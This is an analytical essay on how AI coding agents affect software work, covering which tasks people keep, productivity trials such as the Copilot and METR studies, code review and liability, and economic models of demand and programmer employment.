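AI can do some essential work, though. Brooks counted the design of a program as essential, and agents now do a good deal of design. He also thought that customers can't say exactly what they want until they have tried a version of it, so he recommended building prototypes, which agents have made very cheap. AI could also make it easier to keep people in agreement. *Management Strategies for Normal Technologies*, from the design consultancy IDEO, interprets Brooks's essential difficulties as problems of coordination, communication and keeping a design coherent. A team of ten has 45 pairs of people who might misunderstand each other. One person directing agents avoids most of those misunderstandings, although the agents may still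 get in each other's way, as they did on Bun.

In 2025 the software trainer Jason Gorman restated the old argument that the hard part of programming has always been turning vague and contradictory human thinking into something logically precise. This was true of punched cards, and he expects it to stay true of prompts, because the difficulty is "knowing exactly what to ask for". His argument is persuasive about the difficulty, but it doesn't show that only a programmer can deal with it.

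### "Let customers cancel an order"

Suppose the owner of an online shop gives a coding agent that one-line request. It leaves at least a dozen decisions open.

| Decision | How the agent could settle it |
|---|---|
| Does the customer get a confirmation email? | Default: yes |
| What if the customer clicks "cancel" twice? | Default: refund once |
| What if the bank has reserved the money but not yet taken it? | Read the payment provider's documentation |
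| Can someone without an account cancel? | Copy the check that already lets guests track an order |
| When do the goods go back on sale? | Copy what the shop does with returns |
| How late can a customer cancel? | Ask the warehouse |
| Can a customer cancel one item and keep the rest? | Ask the owner |
| Does the customer get the delivery fee back? | Ask the owner and check the law |
| What about a mug already printed with the customer's name? | Ask the owner |
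| If cancelling one item takes an order below $50, does the customer lose the "10% off over $50" discount? | The owner has to choose |
| What happens to someone who cancels every week? | The owner has to choose, perhaps after it happens |
| Should the shop try to talk people out of cancelling? | The owner has to choose between sales now and goodwill later |

If the agent guesses on all twelve decisions, and each guess independently has a 90% chance of matching what the owner wants, it gets everything right only 28% of the time. If it asks about the last seven and its defaults for the other five are each right 98% of the time, it gets everything right 90% of the time.

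The owner could probably answer most of the questions in ten minutes. Noticing the discount problem before a customer did was traditionally part of an experienced programmer's job. An agent could probably notice it too, if someone told it to look for gaps before writing any code. But no agent can look up a decision that the owner has not yet made, and the owner, who has to make it, may never have written a program.

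Some evidence supports the emphasis on planning. Kravets (2026), in *Your SDLC is your context engineering*, describes a startup that reorganised its work around agents and found that nearly every critical issue still came from planning rather than code. This is one company's experience, and the same pattern would appear if agents made fewer coding mistakes, because planning mistakes would then be a larger share of the total without becoming more common.

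### Decide, execute, deliver

Narayanan and Kapoor divide software work into deciding, executing and delivering. Deciding means framing the problem, specifying a solution and planning. Executing means design and implementation, and delivering includes testing, verification, integration and maintenance. People switch between the three throughout a project. In their view, AI has shrunk the work of executing but left deciding and delivering largely unchanged, so they expect that even instant, perfect execution would make little further difference.

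Narayanan and Kapoor say that writing code "isn't, and never was, the bottleneck". One of their sources is a 2019 paper that put coding at anywhere from 9% to 61% of developers' time, depending on the study, too wide a range to settle the matter. Better evidence comes from a study of 100,000 developers on GitHub, which found that agents increased the code written eightfold but releases by only 30%. Something other than writing code is clearly holding releases back now. Whether better models could remove that obstacle is a separate question, and they give different reasons for the two ends of the sandwich.

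They argue that someone has to make decisions, weighing users' needs, the market, the organisation's priorities and sometimes regulation. Models will take over more of these decisions, but once every firm can delegate a decision to AI, that decision no longer gives any of them an advantage. People then move on to higher-level decisions, and since software keeps getting more complex, there will always be more of those. This explains why firms might keep looking for an advantage, but not why people would be better than models at the higher-level decisions, or why a firm would need as many people to make them.

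They make two arguments about delivering. Today's AI is so unreliable that a team shipping critical code without testing and understanding it would put itself and its customers at risk. Even if AI becomes reliable, society can still choose to hold people responsible through norms, law and policy. They think the engineer would become something like a crane operator, who leaves the heavy lifting to the machine but controls it. To keep that control, engineers would still need a deep understanding of the code and the business, which is the third bottleneck they identify.

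The argument from unreliability could stop holding with the next few models. The argument from law and norms could last, but it is partly a recommendation, and Narayanan is open about this. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote he gave a month after the essay, Narayanan (2026) argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work, and urges people in AI to set clear boundaries instead of simply accepting that AI will do much of their work.

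The picture had also changed slightly by July. Fortune (2026) describes a slide of Narayanan's that shows two hamburgers, and in the one labelled "With AI" the patty has shrunk while both halves of the bun have grown. The growth of the bun matters for jobs. Suppose a feature used to take ten days: two to decide on, six to build and two to deliver. If AI cuts the building to half a day and the other two stages stay the same, the feature takes four and a half days. If those stages double because there is more code to check and more choices to make, it takes eight and a half, and the firm saves little labour.

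### The product engineer

Laurie Voss, a co-founder of npm, the registry from which JavaScript programmers download shared code, explicitly assumes in *We are all Product Engineers now* (2026) that agents will take over delivery as well. Voss says agents are currently poor at reviewing, testing, deploying and monitoring software, but there is "nothing structural" to stop them learning. As evidence, Voss cites benchmarks of real bug fixes, on which the best models went from about 50% to about 95% in two years, and harder ones on which they now score around 59%. These scores are useful evidence about maintenance but much weaker evidence about running a service for millions of users.

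Voss also assumes that demand for software has no practical limit, and concedes that anyone who disagrees will probably think the profession is doomed.

On these assumptions, Voss sorts the work by how long people will keep doing it. Agents have already taken over writing code. They will soon take over reviewing and maintaining it, and then deploying and scaling it. Deciding what to build, defining what counts as good and making software a pleasure to use are "possibly safe", though Voss is least sure about the last.

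Voss is inconsistent about which jobs are safe. One reason given for thinking that deciding what to build is safe is that nobody seems to have tried using an agent for it, but Voss says the same about scaling up, which is on the list of jobs to go. Voss's argument about defining "good" is a better reason to think people will keep deciding what to build. It is hard to see how anyone could know what people consider good without asking them. But an agent can do some of the asking by interviewing customers, showing them two versions and recording which they prefer.

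Voss calls the remaining job product engineering and says it pays $240,000 and nobody is training people for it. Bronsdon (2026), in *Software Engineering is Dead. Long Live Product Engineering*, compares it to the job of the 1960s systems analyst, who studied what an organisation needed before programmers wrote anything. If the job is mostly working out what is needed, programmers will have to compete for it with product managers, designers and people who know the customer's business from the inside.

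Narayanan and Kapoor expect software engineers to keep the work of making software. They acknowledge the forecast that professionals such as lawyers will make their own, but point out that people expected Fortran, COBOL and the database language SQL to open programming to everyone, and none of them did. In their view, the real barrier was always having the judgement to make good decisions and answer for them, rather than learning the syntax. This seems right for a hospital's records system but much less so for small tools. Millions of accountants and office managers already automate their own calculations with spreadsheets, and they aren't generally counted as programmers.

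### Who still reads the code?

At most firms, people still appear to review what agents write, since Chen and Stratton (2026) find in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* that review has become a bottleneck at firms using agents. Narayanan and Kapoor call this supervised work agentic engineering, as distinct from vibe coding, and say it is surprisingly tiring. Willison, who does a lot of it, reports being mentally exhausted by 11 in the morning.

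SWE-chat is a collection of coding-agent sessions that open-source developers agreed to share. The developers saved only 44% of the code that agents produced. Vibe-coded changes introduced security holes at nine times the rate of changes made by people alone. Developers asked agents to explain existing code more often than to write new code (19% of requests against 13%). The developers were volunteers, so the figures may not be typical.

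Developers at the AI companies seem to work differently. Dix reports that developers at Anthropic and OpenAI say they each merge dozens or hundreds of pull requests a week. A developer who merged 100 a week and spent all 40 working hours on review would have 24 minutes for each. Dix infers that these developers no longer check every line and instead spend their time building systems that test the agents' work.

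Dix tried this himself, giving Claude Fable the requirements and a rough design for a feature that lets outside programs read data stored in his company's database. It had a working version 14 hours later, then fixed a few more bugs after he told it to test everything with a running database and two outside programs. A second feature, which copies data from many small databases to a central one, took 28 hours and was still running in a test system months later. He expects software like this to improve through use and testing, without people reviewing the code, but he has not released either feature to customers and doesn't consider them ready for production. He also decided on the architecture himself.

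Several writers have tried to describe this new kind of checking. *Fragments* (2026), on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, quotes a researcher who calls it "supervisory engineering work", meaning directing the AI, evaluating its output and correcting it. *Own the Outer Loop*, from the engineer Addy Osmani's site, recommends that agents investigate, write and test, and that a person responsible for the system then review the evidence and decide whether to go ahead. That decision depends on the quality of the evidence. If the shop's tests never cover an order below the discount threshold, they can all pass without alerting the approver to the problem.

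Ewerlöf (2026), in *Coding is NOT solved*, thinks that people can't own software they don't understand, and lists three cases where nobody needs to read the code: trial versions, personal tools and cyberattacks. Cyberattacks are on the list because someone else suffers if the attacker's code goes wrong. A company might stop reading its code too early for a similar reason, since its customers would suffer some of the harm.

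### Who answers when it fails?

The law generally holds the company responsible, whether or not a person read the code. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its website chatbot gave wrong information about a refund. The airline had in effect argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. New European Union product liability rules, due to apply to products sold after December 9, 2026, treat software as a product. A manufacturer will have to pay for certain kinds of harm from defective software even if nobody was careless.

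Some fields also require a named person to take responsibility. The European Union requires makers of medical devices, which include some software, to have a qualified person responsible for following the rules. In British banking, specific senior managers answer personally for areas such as technology. In 2018 the bank TSB botched a move to a new computer system and locked many customers out of their accounts. A regulator later fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620 for poor oversight of a supplier, but did not fine any programmers.

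Most programmers have no comparable duty. American states license engineers who approve designs for bridges, and the national body that sets the engineering exams introduced one for software in 2013. It dropped the exam in 2019 after only 81 people had taken it. Even rules that require code review don't always call for a human reviewer. The payment card industry's security standard, for example, requires firms to check their own software for weaknesses before release, but lets them use automated tools.

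### Which reasons will last?

*AI is not a normal technology* (theahura, 2026), a pseudonymous blogger's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's wider argument, says that nobody has explained why AI couldn't do any given thing a person can, including managing other AIs. If AI struggles with a task, companies can record people doing it and train on the recordings. This is a strong argument about tasks that people keep only because they are better at them. These seem to include reviewing code for faults, fixing old programs, deploying new ones and spotting the gaps in a request. OpenAI's agents still fail at three-quarters of the jobs that involve writing code to serve its models, so people may keep some of this work for a while, but their advantage is shrinking.

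The shop owner's choice about discounts is different because the right to make it doesn't depend on skill. The owner decides because it is the owner's shop, and would keep that right even if an agent were better at setting prices. The owner may also not know the answer until seeing a draft, and better models won't remove the need to look at it. But the owner can hand the decision to an agent, as owners now hand decisions to managers, so having the right to decide doesn't guarantee anyone a job.

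A court can't usefully fine a language model, so some person or company has to be liable for what it does. That doesn't determine how many people need to check the work. One manager could sign for ten changes a week or ten thousand, depending on how much risk the firm will accept. Insurance could raise that number. A commenter on the website AI as Normal Technology says their firm has begun to sell errors-and-omissions cover, which professionals buy against their own mistakes, for AI agents. If insurers charge little to cover code that nobody has read, firms will have one less reason to pay people to read it. Some of those jobs will last even after models review code better than people do if insurers charge a lot or insist on a human reviewer.

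## Does AI make software teams more productive?

A tool that writes code quickly may save a team much less time overall than it saves on coding if people still have to decide what to build and check the result. Researchers have been trying to measure the saving since 2022. In one trial, programmers with AI finished in less than half the time, and in another they took about a fifth longer. The studies tested different tools on different people and didn't all measure the same thing.

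### The Copilot trials

Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, ran the first controlled trial of GitHub Copilot in May and June 2022, when it could only suggest code as a programmer typed. They hired 95 freelancers and randomly chose who would get Copilot. Each freelancer had to write a simple HTTP server, a program that answers a browser's requests for web pages, and was timed until the program passed 12 automatic tests. Among those who finished, people with Copilot took 71 minutes on average and the others took 161, a saving of 55.8%. With only 35 finishers in each group, the true saving could plausibly be anywhere from 21% to 89%. Three of the four authors worked for GitHub or its owner, Microsoft.

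Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, report a smaller gain from a randomised trial at Google, where developers with AI were about 21% faster.

Both trials used set tasks. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) instead studied the ordinary work of 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer. Each company had randomly chosen which developers could use Copilot first, and the researchers counted the pull requests each developer completed per week.

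Many developers ignored the offer. At Microsoft, only 8.5% of those invited signed up in the first two weeks. People who try new tools may be more productive anyway, so comparing users with non-users would be misleading. The researchers therefore compared everyone who got the offer with everyone who didn't, and attributed the whole difference to the additional developers who used Copilot because of the offer. If the offer raises average output by 10% and gets an additional 40% of developers to use Copilot, the gain per additional user is 25%.

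The estimated gains were 27% at Microsoft, 18% at Accenture and 54% at the manufacturer, but only Microsoft's was statistically distinguishable from zero. The combined estimate is 26%, with a plausible range of about 6% to 46%. Accenture had abandoned another trial after a layoff hit 42% of the participants, and including that trial's rough data lowers the combined estimate to 21%. The evidence on quality is mixed. Reviewers at Microsoft approved a larger share of the changes, while at Accenture the code failed to compile more often.

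*Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of this research, says the 26% figure is roughly half the original Copilot result. The gap is wider than that, because a 55.8% cut in time means getting 126% more done per hour. A developer's week also includes meetings, reviews and planning, which Copilot did little to speed up.

### Slower, but feeling faster

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, objected to both kinds of study. They argued that the HTTP server task was unlike most software work and probably resembled code in the model's training data. They also argued that pull request counts can rise without more work getting done, because developers can split one change into several. Their own trial, at METR, timed real tasks that developers had defined in advance.

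The study included 16 developers with an average of five years' experience on their open-source projects, which averaged 1.1 million lines of code. Each developer listed bugs to fix and features to add, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI for each job. The 246 jobs took about two hours on average. When AI was allowed, most developers used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models at the time.

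Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a plausible range of 2% to 39%. Economics experts had predicted that AI would cut the time by 39%, and machine learning experts had predicted 38%.

Screen recordings show that developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for answers, checking them and doing nothing visible. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. They slowed down most on the tasks they knew best, where they needed the least help and the AI lacked unwritten knowledge about the project. Becker and colleagues caution that AI could well speed up work on small new projects or unfamiliar code.

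The slowdown is less certain than the headlines suggested. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a reanalysis of METR's data, gives the same 19% estimate a range of -0.2% to 41.6%, which just includes no effect. It also finds that developers spent 24% more hours in total when using AI, a measure that gives long tasks more weight. The evidence that developers misjudged their own speed is much stronger, because neither range comes close to the 20% saving they thought they had made. Participants in the first Copilot trial made the opposite mistake, estimating their gain at 35%, well below the measured one.

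### Why METR couldn't just repeat the trial

METR (2026) began a larger version of the study in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones working on more than 800 tasks. AI cut the time tasks took by 18% for the returning developers, with a range from 38% less time to 9% more, and by 4% for the new ones, with a range from 15% less to 9% more. Both ranges include no effect, but the estimate for the original group had changed from a clear slowdown to a probable speedup in under a year.

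METR thinks even these figures are unreliable, mainly because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to risk doing without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20.

A trial can miss nearly all of AI's benefit if developers keep a few tasks out of it. For example, a developer might have ten jobs. Eight take two hours each with or without AI, and the other two take 20 hours each by hand but two hours each with AI. AI cuts the total from 56 hours to 20. If the developer keeps the two long jobs out of the trial, the researchers will find that AI makes no difference.

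METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some people from taking part. Some participants ran several agents at once and couldn't say how long each task had taken. METR concludes that the true speed-up is probably larger than it measured, but that its data are only very weak evidence of how much larger.

One way to avoid the problem is to give everyone set tasks, so that participants can't hold back the ones they dread. Bennett et al. (2026), in *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development*, registered a one-day experiment at a firm in India in which programmers attempt 14 tasks with different levels of AI help, and the models also attempt every task alone. But a single day of set work leaves out most of what METR's first trial studied, which was people working on projects they had known for years.

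### A company that ordered a doubling

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged within 12 months. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many.

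Developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, so this wasn't an experiment. The researchers compared each developer's change after starting with the change over the same months among colleagues whose use of AI had stayed the same. If one developer goes from 20 pull requests to 30 while those colleagues go from 20 to 24, the estimated effect of AI is the rise from 24 to 30, or 25%. This works only if the developer would otherwise have kept pace with the colleagues. Adopters weren't already pulling ahead before they started, which supports that assumption.

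The main estimate is that AI raised output by 46%. About 12% came as soon as a developer started using it, and the rest built up with continued use. The size of the gain is uncertain, because two stricter methods put the average at only 14% and 18%, and the 18% could be due to chance. He and colleagues think those methods understate a gain that grows over time. The rest of the doubling in output happened across the whole company at once in early 2026, and AI could have caused anywhere from none to all of it.

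A target like this can lead people to split their work into smaller pieces, but the typical pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. The gain was 44% in projects created since 2022 and a statistically uncertain 12% in older ones, which fits METR's finding that AI helped little in large, mature projects. The company also gave its developers unlimited tokens, so other firms would probably see smaller gains. Spending on Claude Code, the main tool, rose from $42 per developer per month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026.

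The share of pull requests that developers later reverted, or undid, did not rise. This is only partly reassuring, because teams often fix a fault with another change instead of undoing the first one, and a revert count doesn't measure how hard working code will be to maintain.

Review changed much more. The number of pull requests tripled, but the number of people reviewing them grew by only half, so each reviewer had twice as many to handle. The company coped mainly by automating. The share of pull requests with an automated AI review rose from 19% to 84%, while the share that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68% and the share in which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. Pull requests the company labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to get from their first human review to merging. Part of the doubling therefore depended on people checking less, and it may take years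 to find out what harm that does.

### More code, but few more releases

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked code further towards its release to customers in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, National Bureau of Economic Research working paper 35275. This seems to be the study of 100,000 GitHub developers that Narayanan and Kapoor relied on. The researchers worked out when each developer began using an AI tool, then matched that person with a similarly active developer from exactly a year earlier. They chose the earlier year because many of today's apparent non-users may be using AI privately.

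People often pick up a new tool at the start of a busy spell, which could make any tool look effective. To check for this, the researchers applied the same method to two products without AI. GitHub Pro, a paid subscription, had no lasting effect. Docker, which packages software so that it runs the same way on different machines, was followed by 23% more commits. Docker itself may have caused some of that increase, so busy spells could probably explain a rise of at most 23%. Agents that work alongside the developer raised commits by 109%.

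The gains shrink at almost every step from writing code to releasing software. These are the effects 21 to 30 weeks after a developer started:

| Measure | Autocomplete | Agents alongside the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% |

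Adding up all the tools, including agents that work unattended, commits rose by 180%, projects by about 50% and releases by about 30%.

Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026), in *Who is using AI to code?*, found a far smaller effect in an earlier period. They trained a program to recognise AI-written code and estimated that AI was writing 29% of new Python functions in the United States but had raised programmers' output of public code by only 3.6%. Nearly all the gain went to experienced programmers, whereas Cui and colleagues had found that newer developers gained most.

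Demirer and colleagues also looked at the software that reached the public. New iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026, and new extensions for the Chrome browser more than doubled. Yet the new apps together got no more use in their first three months than earlier, smaller batches had. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from 79% to 86%. Many of the extra apps may be poor, or people may have limited time to look for new ones. The researchers can't tell which explanation is right.

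### Why large gains in coding become small gains in software

If coding takes a share s of the work and AI makes it k times faster, total output rises by a factor of

1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

Suppose a feature takes ten days, three of them spent coding, and AI makes the coding five times faster. Coding then takes 0.6 days, the other work still takes seven, and the feature takes 7.6. Output rises by a factor of 10/7.6, or about 1.32. Even if coding took no time, the feature would still take seven days, and the factor would be about 1.43. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made the same argument in 1967 about speeding up part of a computation.

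Under the formula, lines of code can rise by 741% while releases rise by 20%. If coding took 23% of the work and became instant, releases would rise by 30%, which is what Demirer and colleagues found for all the tools together. That 23% is within the range of estimates for the share of time developers spend coding, but this is only a rough check because releases vary so much in size.

Teams can get past this limit if AI also speeds up the rest of the work. Halving the other seven days while coding time stayed the same would cut the feature to 6.5 days, which saves more time than making coding instant. If coding also became five times faster, the feature would take 4.1 days and the team would produce 2.4 times as much. Agents are already doing some of this other work, which includes testing, review and release.

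Demirer and colleagues' results suggest that this has begun. They fitted a model to the autocomplete figures to estimate how well extra code can make up for a shortage of human effort at the next stage. Their estimate was 0.25, on a scale where 0 means not at all. At that value, even an unlimited supply of code would raise the number of finished files by only about 59%. Agents raised it by 187%, so they must be helping with later stages as well as the typing. But they raised releases by only 20%, which suggests that people were holding up the last steps.

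Better models may already be loosening the limit further. Among the earliest users of Claude Code, the gain in commits rose sharply after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. For the same release, He and colleagues found no extra gain among AI users, but by early 2026 they had few non-users left for comparison. Both studies track developers only into the spring of 2026, before the release of Claude Fable 5 and later models.

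Removing the bottleneck also depends on how managers use the time saved. Chen and Stratton's *Does AI Assistance Mean Engineers Are Doing Less Coding Work?* analysed about 17 million work items from 500 companies. Before firms adopted Copilot or Cursor, 54% of an average engineer's tasks were of the kind AI helps with most, and the share rose by one percentage point afterwards. Engineers seem to have spent the time on more coding, the stage that needed it least. In Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, Demirer recommends smaller teams, with more people assigned to merging, releasing and maintaining software. That would help only if those people, or the agents working with them, can keep up with the extra code.

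### What the measures miss

Time per task is the most direct measure of productivity, but it leaves out work that nobody would have attempted without AI. It can also hide differences in what developers produce. In METR's first trial, developers wrote 47% more lines of code per expected hour of work when they could use AI, and it is unclear whether they got more done or just wrote longer code.

For the same reason, lines of code are the worst guide. Pull requests are better because a colleague usually has to accept them, though that check is weaker if the colleague approves without reading. Releases are closer to what customers receive, but a release can contain a year's work or one corrected typo, and many websites update continuously without numbered releases. Most developers in Demirer and colleagues' sample had made no releases in the weeks before they adopted AI, so the researchers had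 to leave them out of that comparison.

Downloads and ratings show whether anyone wanted the software, but only for public apps, and much of the world's software runs inside a single organisation. An internal tool that saved every librarian an hour a week would never appear in an app store, and its value might show up only in the library's staff rota.

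## Would cheaper software mean fewer programmers?

If AI lets each programmer produce more, the number of programmers depends on how much more software people buy when it gets cheaper. Economists have a standard way of estimating the effect, but nobody has measured that increase in demand well, so the result can be hopeful or bleak for programmers depending on the figure used.

### The elasticity of demand

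The relevant number is the elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly purchases respond to price. At an elasticity of 2, a 1% price cut raises purchases by about 2%. A price cut raises total spending if elasticity is above 1 (elastic demand) and lowers it if elasticity is below 1 (inelastic demand).

Bessen (2018), in *AI and Jobs*, derives the link to employment. Suppose labour is the only cost of making software, and competition forces firms to pass every saving on to customers. If each programmer comes to produce A times as much, the price falls to 1/A of its old level. With an elasticity of e, people then buy A^e times as much. Each unit takes 1/A as much labour, so the number of programmers changes by a factor of

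A^e / A = A^(e − 1)

| Elasticity | Purchases when output per programmer doubles | Programmers when it doubles | Programmers when it rises tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | × 1.41 | × 0.71 | × 0.32 |
| 1 | × 2 | × 1 | × 1 |
| 1.5 | × 2.83 | × 1.41 | × 3.16 |

When the made-up firm halved the price of its library systems, its sales tripled in the good case, an elasticity of about 1.6, and rose by half in the bad case, an elasticity of about 0.6. In this formula, faster progress in AI magnifies whichever effect the elasticity produces, but doesn't by itself make job losses more likely.

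### When prices fall by less

The formula makes the hopeful case look stronger than it is because it treats programmers' pay as the whole price of software. The price of an accounting package also covers designers, sales staff, customer support and the seller's profit.

Suppose a firm has 100 equally paid staff, and 30 of them write code. AI doubles the speed of coding but doesn't speed up any other work. A product that cost $100 to make, $30 of it for coding, now costs $85, so the price falls by only 15%. But each product needs half as much coding, so sales have to double to keep all 30 programmers busy. For a 15% price cut to double sales, the price elasticity of demand has to be about 4.3.

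| Elasticity | Programmers | Other staff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 16 | 76 | 92 |
| 1 | 18 | 82 | 100 |
| 1.5 | 19 | 89 | 108 |
| 4.3 | 30 | 141 | 171 |

With an elasticity of 1.5, the number of programmers rose by 41% in the first calculation but now falls by more than a third. The firm hires more people in other jobs, because it sells more products and each one still needs as much design, selling and support as before.

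If the AI costs $3 per product, the price falls by even less, 12%, and the elasticity has to reach 5.4. Firms may also keep some of the saving as profit. Even if labour were the only cost, a firm that doubled its programmers' output and passed on half the saving would cut its price by 25%. At an elasticity of 1.5, it would then need 23% fewer programmers.

The table assumes that programmers only write code. Most software developers also do some of the deciding, testing and releasing. If the same 100 people shared all the work, AI would have raised their output per person by about 18%, and their number would grow at any elasticity above 1. Jobs that consist only of writing code to someone else's design are therefore in much more danger than jobs that cover all the work of making software.

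The coding share also varies between kinds of business. Crane and Soto report that about 40% of coders work in computer systems design, which is largely contract work for other firms. Programmers' time probably makes up most of the price of that work, so AI could cut its price more than that of other software. A company that writes software for its own use keeps the saving itself.

### How much software do people want?

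Voss's forecast of product engineering assumes unlimited demand for software. In *We are all Product Engineers now*, Voss argues that most existing software is bad because the people who need it can't afford better, citing the websites of dentists, schools and government departments. Small firms run on "a spreadsheet and a group chat and a person who remembers stuff". Voss also cites developers' high pay as evidence of demand. High pay does show that good developers are scarce at today's prices, but it is weak evidence of how much more software people would buy at a tenth of the price. Demand may be limited even then, since a dentist who gets a good website may not want a second one.

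O'Reilly supposes that AI makes programmers ten times as productive and also creates 20 times as many worthwhile uses for programming, which would take twice as many programmers. In Bessen's formula, that amounts to an elasticity of 1.3. O'Reilly chose the 20 for illustration, so the example is not evidence that demand will grow that much. He also expects firms to use some of the extra capacity to improve quality. He says one frame of a recent Marvel film may take as long to render as Pixar's entire first film did, although computers are now far faster.

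Narayanan and Kapoor contrast software with food. People can eat only so much, so mechanisation eliminated most farm jobs, but the amount of software in the world has grown a millionfold, and a modern car runs on about 100 million lines of code. They conclude that demand for software is highly elastic and far from its limit. But over the same period computers also became vastly cheaper, the internet arrived and incomes rose, so the millionfold growth doesn't show how much of the increase came from cheaper programming.

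The closest thing to an estimate of the price elasticity of demand for software comes from Bessen's 2026 figures for the United States. He puts growth in real software output at about 9.3% a year and growth in output per developer since 2022 at 6.0% a year. If that productivity growth cut prices by 6% a year, and lower prices explained all the growth in output, the elasticity would be about 1.55. Another 50% gain in productivity would then raise the number of developers by about a quarter.

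But some of that growth would have happened without price cuts. If output would have grown by 4% a year anyway, the elasticity is only about 0.9, and the same 50% gain would cut the number of developers by about 5%. Bessen doesn't present his figures as an elasticity, and he calls the recent productivity data only suggestive. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) also concludes that productivity gains alone can't settle whether demand will grow more than proportionally.

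### What happened to cotton

Even a good estimate for today might not stay accurate. In *AI and Jobs*, Bessen shows that demand for cotton cloth went from elastic to inelastic. During the 19th century, American mills raised their output per worker nearly 30-fold, while consumption of cotton cloth rose 100-fold. The industry so needed roughly three times as much labour, even though machines took over most of the work on each yard.

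Bessen's explanation is that people value different uses of a product differently. Someone will pay a lot for a first set of clothes and much less for curtains. When cloth is expensive, each price cut makes many new uses affordable. Once people have all the clothes and curtains they want, further cuts barely raise demand. He estimates that the elasticity of demand fell from 2.13 in 1810 to 0.02 in 1995 for cotton, from 3.49 in 1860 to 0.16 in 1982 for steel, and from 6.77 in 1910 to 0.15 in 2007 for cars. American mills weaving cotton and synthetic cloth had over 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011, though imports account for some of that loss.

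Demand for a particular program can run out in the same way. A library needs one loan system, and a better one replaces the old one. This hasn't happened to software as a whole so far because people keep inventing new kinds of it, which was much harder to do with cloth. Schmidt (2026), in *Everyone Gets Jevons Paradox Wrong*, doubts that firms have enough good ideas to keep this going, and argues that a shortage of ideas holds them back more than a shortage of developers. The flood of little-used iPhone apps that Demirer and colleagues tracked is weak evidence for his view. AI could also saturate demand for software much sooner than happened with cotton, whose price took more than a century to fall.

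### Customers who make their own

A library that wants a new program may not need a programmer to make it. End-user programming means writing programs for one's own use, as an accountant does with spreadsheet formulas. Sarkar (2023), in *Will Code Remain a Relevant User Interface for End-User Programming*, proposed that AI would greatly expand what such people can do and how much of it they do. Sarkar called this the "generative shift hypothesis" and assumed it in order to ask whether these users would still need to see code.

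Users might still need programmers to catch mistakes. Sarkar cites a test in which someone asked how many Super Bowls New Orleans had won, and the AI wrote a program that counted the games the city had hosted. The program would have run without an error and given a believable number. Today's models are much less likely to make that mistake, but a user who can't read the code still has to find such errors some other way.

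*The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) compares the costs of buying and building software. An organisation that buys a program pays for the subscription, for connecting it to other systems and for administering it, and bears the cost of being locked in. An organisation that builds one pays to write it, check it, move data into it, host it and maintain it, and bears the expected cost of failures. AI agents have made the writing much cheaper, but it is less clear how far they have cut the other costs. Malo and colleagues therefore expect organisations to replace small, self-contained tools first, such as a program that merges PDF files, and large or heavily regulated systems later.

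Some organisations have begun building software instead of buying it. Malo and colleagues cite a McKinsey survey from May and June 2026 in which 32% of respondents said their organisation had skipped at least one software purchase because it could build the functions with coding agents. The survey doesn't measure how much money was involved, and a skipped purchase could be as small as a cheap screen recorder. Purchased software's share of US investment rose over the same period, so any loss of sales is still too small to show up in the national figures.

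When firms stop buying software, the total work spent on it doesn't always fall. Suppose 20 programmers make a booking system for 1,000 small firms. If each firm instead spends one week a year building and repairing its own, that adds up to 1,000 weeks, or about 20 full-time jobs. The amount of work is the same, but receptionists and office managers now do it. If a firm gives the job to its own developers, the programming has only moved from the seller to the customer.

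This is a serious problem for the argument from unmet demand. The people Voss describes, who can't afford good software today, are much the same people who might make their own. Schmidt expects the largest new wave of software to come from restaurant owners, coaches and teachers, who never employed developers and never will. Their programs wouldn't put developers out of work, because these people were never customers, but the programs would meet the demand that is supposed to create the new jobs.

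Narayanan and Kapoor expect software engineers to keep most of this work, though they concede that the distinction may be "semantic". They are confident that people will spend more time getting computers to do new things, but less sure that today's software engineers will adapt best.

### Easy tasks, hard tasks and pay

Employment and pay don't have to move together. The economist David Autor and the computer scientist Neil Thompson argue that the outcome depends on which tasks a machine takes over. In *Expertise* (2025), they compare two American office jobs that computers transformed between 1980 and 2018.

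| | Accounting clerks | Inventory clerks |
|---|---|---|
| What computers mostly took over | Easier tasks, such as basic bookkeeping | Harder tasks, such as working out prices |
| What was left | Solving problems in the accounts | Counting and stocking |
| Number employed | 1.62 million, then 1.11 million | 0.54 million, then 1.48 million |
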